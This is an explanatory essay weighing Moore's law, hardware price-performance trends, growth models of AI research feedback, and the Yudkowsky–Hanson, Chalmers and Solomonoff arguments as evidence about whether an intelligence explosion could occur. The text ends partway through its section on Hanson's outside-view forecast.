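# Moore's law, the evolution of intelligence and human reasoning errors as evidence about an intelligence explosion

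## What an intelligence explosion is and what evidence could show

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human ability. The idea dates from the 1960s. Its supporters expect that once machines can do the work of the people who design them, each improvement will come faster than the last, until years of progress fit into months or less. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides claims of this kind into three parts: a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerated growth in that quantity, and a break in human history as the result.

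Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Theorists have therefore relied on indirect evidence, mainly the growth of computing hardware, the evolution of human intelligence, and psychology experiments on human reasoning errors. None of this evidence directly measures machines improving machines, so each piece needs an argument for how it bears on an intelligence explosion.

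A general economic boom would not count as an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy staffed by software copies of human brains and concluded that it would double in size every few months. But Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson did not try to model any agent smarter than existing people, or to ask whether such an agent could invent an even smarter one.

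### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated 1965, sometimes 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky's quotation ends there, but a book extract on Bookmate includes the rest of the sentence, which adds the proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

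Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that intelligence approaches a ceiling not far above where it started.

In *The Singularity*, his name for the intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies the premise that would close this gap. The premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse), and the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the thesis. If it holds and every generation is 10% more intelligent than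 its maker, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, if a gain of 10% led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep rising, but never to more than about 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average human is small on any grand scale, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designs nothing of importance. This defence is weak because it compares two points within the human range and assumes that the pattern continues above it. Chalmers partly concedes this, calling diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines would choose not to bring one about.

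Whether the thesis holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if it is true on one scale, it will almost certainly be false on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. In chess, for example, Yudkowsky observes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only linear gains in search depth, and apparently in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The returns look steeply diminishing in Elo but much better in odds, because Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Chalmers suggests replacing "intelligence" with a specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and then asking which other abilities rise with it.

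### Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, framed the question as one about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement an AI system gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

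Fermi brought k to 1.0006 by withdrawing a neutron-absorbing rod. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the pile down. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them, at the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as how many neutrons it produces. Fermi could calculate the threshold in advance, but Yudkowsky complains that nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms. He says he offers the pile as a simple starting case, not as an argument by analogy.

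He then sketches three positions.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, most search problems get exponentially harder, so an amount of work w put into self-improvement returns only about log(w), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third equals the second to three decimal places. People could build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one.

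If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributes loosely to Hanson, AI joins that process and gradually speeds it up, but no single system contributes more than a tiny share of the total.

An "intelligence explosion" proper is the case where k is well above 1. People have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. It could do so quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more servers, without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky also argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not need ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to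 *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

The comparison fails in one respect, because the reaction in a pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time, while an intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink.

### Onset and speed

Whether and when machines will reach human-level intelligence is a separate question from how fast they will improve afterwards, and Chalmers gives the two questions separate premises. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His argument for what follows, the proportionality thesis, does not depend on either date. Machines that match human researchers in 2030 might still improve slowly afterwards, and a delay until 2100 would not rule out rapid improvement.

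A fact that helps answer one question may be useless for the other. A trend in computing power might help predict when a machine will first have as much computing power as a brain, but it wouldn't show what that machine could do for AI research. Chalmers doubts its value even for predicting timing, because he regards software as the bigger bottleneck.

"Human level" is also a rough marker of when an intelligence explosion would start. Skill at AI research starts the feedback, and Chalmers allows that a system well below human level overall could start it if the system could improve itself. Chan and colleagues think machines may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success.

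### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard way of describing how research effort turns into better technology, and several recent papers apply it to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives it in roughly this form, after the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, and δ is a constant. The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a year.

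The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate the same research team can achieve.

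Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. When λ is 1, the equation implies that A^β rises linearly with cumulative research, a result that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives in general form. Once cumulative research is large, doubling it doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. When λ is below 1, r has the same meaning as long as research effort grows at a constant percentage rate.

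While people do the research, S depends on how many of them there are and who pays them. The feedback loop closes when machines do the research, because better AI software then increases S. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the usual way to model this. A stands for how efficiently AI software uses computing power, so the amount of machine labour equals the available computing power multiplied by A. If computing power is fixed, S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

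The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table shows the results for λ = 1, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | First 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
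| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% shorter | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 9.2 years in total. With r at 0.8, progress slows but never stops, which is a much milder outcome than Yudkowsky's logarithmic fizzle. The two curves look similar at first, since the first three doublings take 2.7 years with r at 1.2 and 3.6 years with r at 0.8. Anyone watching the growth as it happened would need good data to tell which curve it was following.

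The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the total rises to 15 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports the central values in Chan and colleagues' supplement as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which would make each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Measurements of r for AI are few and uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9.

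### Where the model stops working

A finite total time means that A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Physical and practical limits would stop the acceleration long before then, and the curve would flatten into an S-shape. The model can still be useful if it fits over a large range first, because a thousandfold or millionfold improvement would be momentous whatever happened afterwards.

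One such limit is the time each round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can last three months or more. In the example with r at 1.2, the thirteenth doubling already takes only three months, and by then A is about 4,000 times its starting level. After that, the smooth curve assumes that new machines contribute to further improvement continuously, but in practice they arrive in batches. Ord proves that if a round can never be shorter than some fixed minimum, A cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain per round. Growth could still outpace any exponential, so a minimum round time does not rule out an explosion.

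A more damaging objection is that the simple loop treats S as labour, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu examine this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If extra labour substitutes easily for experiments, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it substitutes poorly, a fixed stock of computing power limits useful research effort, and an explosion through software alone requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. They find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

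Efficiency is also different from intelligence. When A measures efficiency, an explosion in A means vastly more machine researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. In the stricter model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion happens only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. A value of r measured for software efficiency therefore does not settle what would happen to intelligence.

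### What each body of evidence could contribute

The hardware record shows how fast one technology improved while people did the research, and if one also knows how much research they did, it gives a value of r for that technology. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, which Chalmers takes as a reason to think that engineers can produce it too, and much faster. How hard the task was for evolution is evidence about when they might succeed. The pace at which human ancestors gained ability is evidence about returns, and so about how fast progress would be afterwards. Experiments on reasoning errors are evidence about headroom, since people who reason badly in systematic ways cannot be at the limit of what is possible. This affects how far intelligence could increase before it levels off, but doesn't show how fast it would increase. The experiments are also a reason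 for caution about forecasters, both optimists and sceptics, who may make the same errors when they interpret the other evidence.

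## The record of progress in computer hardware

### Moore's two predictions

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing costs. Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of its silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

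By the time of *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore had co-founded Intel and the yearly doubling had held. He attributed the growth of about 65,000-fold since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, finer lines had made them 32 times denser, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", mostly designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given a doubling every 1.7 years, and Moore predicted that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law still uses the two-year version and adds that costs rise only minimally.

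*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives another familiar doubling time, 18 months, for computing speed, which also rose as transistors shrank. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months gives about a 10,000-fold gain, compared with a million-fold gain from doubling every year and a 1,000-fold gain from doubling every two years.

### Why clock speeds stalled

Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into a design rule in 1974. A switching transistor uses power proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge needed to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, C falls by a factor of 1.4, V² halves, and f can rise by a factor of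 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip runs faster without running hotter.

This arrangement, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005 because the voltage could not keep falling. Lowering a transistor's switching threshold by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through it when it is off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink and the same rise in clock speed double the heat from each square millimetre. Designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of 30% a year. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, a rise of 2.5% a year.

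Transistor density kept rising. That Pentium 4 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 98 million. The two chips do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it implies growth of 28% a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Energy efficiency also kept improving, though more slowly than before. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, and Koomey later put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years. New chips continued to benefit programs that can split their work into many simultaneous operations, as neural networks can, but did much less for programs that must run one step at a time.

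### What a dollar buys

AI developers can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, so they care most about price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys after inflation. William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. Nearly all of this came after a break around the Second World War. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that computer power grew perhaps tenfold in the century before the break, and by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend from 1940 to 2001 would have expected a fourfold gain, but the actual gain was about 400 billion-fold.

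Much of the acceleration in Nordhaus's figures came from one break, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, and growth has not kept speeding up since. This weakens the support that an intelligence explosion might seem to get from studies, which Farmer and Lafond mention, that find faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over long periods. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly in this century but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

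The best current data series for AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing two Nvidia chips over a longer period gives the same rate. The GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years.

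The table converts the doubling times to yearly factors. It includes an older estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), which the research group AI Impacts reports as a tenfold gain every 5.6 years.

| Measure | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip at lowest cost (Moore, 1965) | 1 year | 2.00 |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975 prediction) | 2 years | 1.41 |
| Computing efficiency, century before the Second World War (Nordhaus) | 30 years | 1.02 |
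| Computer power, 1940–2001 (Nordhaus) | 1.6 years | 1.55 |
| Instructions per second per dollar (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1.7 years | 1.51 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.49 |

The three post-war rates agree closely, but the Epoch figure is an average of uneven growth. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch also had to use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach. It priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia's.

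### Transistor and memory prices in 2026

Transistors may no longer be getting cheaper at the newest manufacturing process, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls 2-nanometre. Press reports differ on the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs 10–20% more than a 3-nanometre one. The trade site Design & Reuse gives prices of $30,000 for 2-nanometre and about $20,000 for 3-nanometre, and concludes that the cost per transistor will rise for the first time at a major new process. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* also gives $30,000 but calls it a 66% increase, and cites an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade.

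The cost of a transistor also depends on how many fit on the wafer. Live in the Future, a minor website, puts the gain in density at 15–23%. If that is right, a 50% rise in the wafer price makes each transistor 22–30% more expensive, while a rise of 10–20% leaves the cost between 11% lower and 4% higher. Even an 11% fall is far smaller than under the old pattern, in which density doubled at a steady wafer price and the cost per transistor halved.

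AI chips have still become cheaper per operation. In Epoch AI's data, the Blackwell GB200 delivers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100, though TSMC makes both on versions of the same process. Chip prices cover packaging, memory and profit as well as wafers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor silicon, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%. Cutting that margin to 50% would halve Nvidia's prices, which would improve performance per dollar as much as 1.7 years of normal progress, with no change in technology.

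In 2026 prices rose instead. Fortune reports that server builders have told large customers to expect price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on Nvidia systems shipped early in 2027, because memory makers cannot keep up with demand. For an unchanged chip, a 15% increase cancels about four months of progress at Epoch's average rate. Rents have risen more. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when the chip was more than three years old. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median on-demand rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the models on offer changed in between.

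The shortage has raised the price of computing, at least for buyers who rent. Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, so it includes none of this increase. The shortage can end quickly once memory makers add capacity, so the 2026 prices are weak evidence about the long-run trend.

### Why AI training compute grows faster than chips improve

Anyone who forecast AI from hardware trends alone would have badly underestimated how much computing developers would use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in computing, close to the observed rate.

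At 49% a year, improvements in price-performance would have raised training compute only tenfold over the period in which it rose 10,000-fold. Developers supplied the other factor of 1,000 by spending more. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms, which attributes about a quarter to better price-performance and about three quarters to higher spending. This assumes that the 49% rate, which Epoch measured from 2023, also held in the three years before.

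Epoch AI has also divided the growth into physical components, using models released since 2018. Training compute for these models grew about 4.2-fold a year.

| Component | Yearly factor | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because Epoch lacks some figures for some models. Spending has no separate row because it funds all three.

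Neither spending nor the length of training runs can keep growing at these rates for long. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, and that leading models will reach this length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. The supply of chips is a tighter constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, so training runs that grow fivefold a year take a rapidly rising share of the world's chips. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, reposted by Human Progress, found that the cost and power needs of the leading machines doubled every year, and projected that the leading machine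 in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts. If spending on training stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, doubling every 21 months instead of every five.

### How reliable extrapolation has been

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past trends in cost predict later ones. For 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, they took each past year in turn, forecast later costs from the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

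y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate in this model, so after a bad year costs continue from the new, worse level instead of returning to the old trend line.

For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly K²·(τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same amount of error every year. With only five years of data, the second term is larger for forecasts more than five years ahead.

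The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to cluster. After the authors adjusted for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well for forecasts of up to 20 years. Their figures for transistors are a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 over 38 years of data. Put into the adjusted formula, they give these forecasts for the number of transistors a dollar buys:

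| Years ahead | Central forecast of improvement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7 to 55 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 15 to 1,500 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590 to 820,000 |

Transistors improved so quickly that even the enormous-looking range at 20 years amounts to being only about seven years ahead of or behind schedule. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have used this record to predict that computing would reach a given level in about 20 years, if they allowed for an error of several years.

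The test used a favourable selection of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Their results therefore apply to technologies that are already improving. Progress tended to be a little slower than forecast beyond 11 years, though they had few data for forecasts that long.

Recent reports on transistor costs are hard to fit into the model. If the cost per transistor has not fallen in ten years, it is more than four standard deviations above the central forecast, too far for ordinary shocks to explain. Either the drift changed, or costs on the newest manufacturing process poorly reflect what buyers pay for transistors in general.

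Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production instead of to time, offers little independent support. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when either Wright's law or Moore's law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. Neither test covers the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which the average rate of improvement changes because machines have taken over the research.

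### Physical limits

In 1975 Moore expected that the size of atoms would not limit progress for many years. That limit is now foreseeable. Each transistor on an H100 chip occupies on average a square about 100 nanometres wide, while the repeating unit of a silicon crystal is 0.54 nanometres wide. Shrinking the square to the width of that unit would allow 15 more doublings of density in a flat layer. No working transistor could be that small, because electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick, so the real number must be lower. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers, but the lower layers are harder to cool.

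In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT·ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or 240 million times as much. An ordinary chip erases many bits in each operation. If it erases a thousand, its energy efficiency can double 18 more times before reaching Landauer's limit, compared with 28 times if it erased only one.

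A chip also loses energy in its wires and through leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, included these losses and estimated that chips built with today's standard transistor technology could become about 200 times more efficient. That is between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years at one doubling every two years. The estimate depends on uncertain engineering assumptions, and it does not cover other designs, such as reversible computers, which would avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Still, it suggests that an explosion relying on improvements to today's kind of chip would run out of efficiency gains before reaching a thousandfold improvement. Further growth in computing would then need more power plants and chip factories, or a different kind of computer.

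## What would happen to chip progress if machines did the research

Human researchers produced all the hardware progress on record, and their brains did not get faster as the chips did. In the feedback argument from Moore's law, computer programs replace these researchers and run on the chips they design, so each faster chip also speeds up work on the next one.

Yudkowsky gives the arithmetic in a form he calls "fully naive". With human researchers, computing speed doubles in 18 months. Machine researchers who start at human speed also need 18 months for their first doubling, but then they think twice as fast and get through the next 18 months' worth of work in 9. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and so on:

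18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into three years, but the first seven are the important part. They would take all but nine days of that time and make chips 128 times faster, whereas human researchers would have made them four times faster.

### The equation behind the sum

In the sum above, the researchers get new chips only at the end of each doubling. If they benefit from every improvement at once, the calculation becomes a differential equation. Let t be calendar time and y the working time that the researchers have experienced. In suitable units, computing speed is e^y, which is Moore's law with working time in place of calendar time. Researchers who run on the chips experience time at a rate equal to that speed, so

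y′ = e^y, which has the solution y = −log(c − t)

Computing speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the constant c. For a doubling time of 18 months, c is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. That is ten months sooner than the sum gives, because the machines doing the research speed up continuously instead of only after each doubling.

This is a special case of the model in which the growth rate of A is δ · S^λ · A^(−β). Here A is computing speed, and research effort S rises in proportion to it. Ideas never get harder to find, so a month of working time improves chips by the same percentage however advanced they already are. This means λ is 1 and β is 0.

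The answer depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the 36 months become 61. With β at 0.8, the 36 months become nearly 12 years, and with β at 1, the doubling time stays at 18 months indefinitely.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

The argument is older than Yudkowsky's version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years.

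Solomonoff's model also includes the cost of the machine researchers, which makes it more realistic than the simple sum. He expressed yearly spending as a percentage of the initial price of a machine workforce equal to the whole human computer science community. In the model, computing power reaches infinity in about 4.6 years if spending is 100% of that price, 11 years if it is 10%, and 21.5 years if it is 1%. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets so much cheaper along the way. He guessed that such a workforce would cost $100 million by about 2025 and that spending might be $10 million a year, in which case computing power would reach infinity around 2036.

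He did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He most doubted the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially, since past declines had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely within those 11 years.

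In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) reached the same equation as Yudkowsky by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power. He called this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If it rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity again, which surprised him.

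Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out the cases in between. If x grows at a rate proportional to some power of x, it reaches infinity in finite time whenever that power is above 1. When λ is 1, that power is 2 − β, so this is the same condition as r above 1. The feedback argument can therefore still hold if difficulty rises a good deal, but not on the same timetable, since x takes ten times as long to reach infinity with a power of 1.1 as with a power of 2.

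In 1996, Yudkowsky used a version of this scenario with two-year doublings to claim that computing power would become infinite four years after machine researchers matched human ones. Robin Hanson (1996) replied on the same mailing list that "computer power does not equal smartness". Yudkowsky (1998) later described the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible forecast, partly because he saw no justification for assuming that computing power would keep doubling every 18 months forever.

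### The exchange with Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating hardware trends, had a chart with a single Moore's law curve on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, when they first met, why the curve did not bend upwards once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it. Yudkowsky stresses that Kurzweil was answering on the spot in 2001 and may have changed his mind since.

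A law about calendar years and a law about years of research predict the same curve as long as researchers think at a constant speed. Their predictions differ only once researchers speed up, so the hardware record cannot directly show which law is correct.

In the model, Kurzweil's suggestion requires β to equal λ. If both are 1, each doubling of chip speed must make the next exactly twice as hard. Yudkowsky objects that human engineers would then have slowed down long ago. A research force of constant size would have needed 18 months for one doubling, three years for the next and six for the one after, and nothing like that happened. For the trend to stay steady, chips would have to become harder to improve just as machines took over the research, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

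The objection is weakened by the enormous growth of the human research force, because growing effort can hide growing difficulty. If effort had doubled every time chips did, β would equal λ, and Kurzweil's unbroken curve would not require a coincidence. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if chips doubled more often than research effort did.

He argues more convincingly that the passage of time does not itself cause chip progress. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds a million times faster than ours are physically possible. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. Such minds seem very unlikely to still need 18 months to design their next chip.

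### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers already use computers in their work, but Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), that this feedback is much weaker than it would be if the engineers themselves ran on the chips. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later would change the doubling time from 18 months to something like 19 or 17. If the engineers ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

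He admitted that his figures for Intel are guesses. They also fit poorly with his later remark that nobody can design a chip with two billion transistors without a computer's help. If that is true, engineers with much older machines might lose far more than a month. But the distinction is sound, because better tools speed up only some of an engineer's tasks.

Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest economic growth models. He also pointed to the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on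 thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's inventions hadn't sped up the team's engineering enough to sustain another round of inventions. Both explanations fit the case, which shows at least that a loop of self-improvement can exist and still be too weak to accelerate.

### The outside view and the Lucas critique

These disagreements stemmed from a dispute about how to forecast something new. Hanson favours the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the current one. Psychologists have found that, for familiar projects, this works better than detailed planning.

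Hanson used past jumps to much faster growth as his similar cases. He counted four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he inferred that another transition was perhaps already due, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years now. Hanson thus forecast a large acceleration without needing to assume minds better than human ones.

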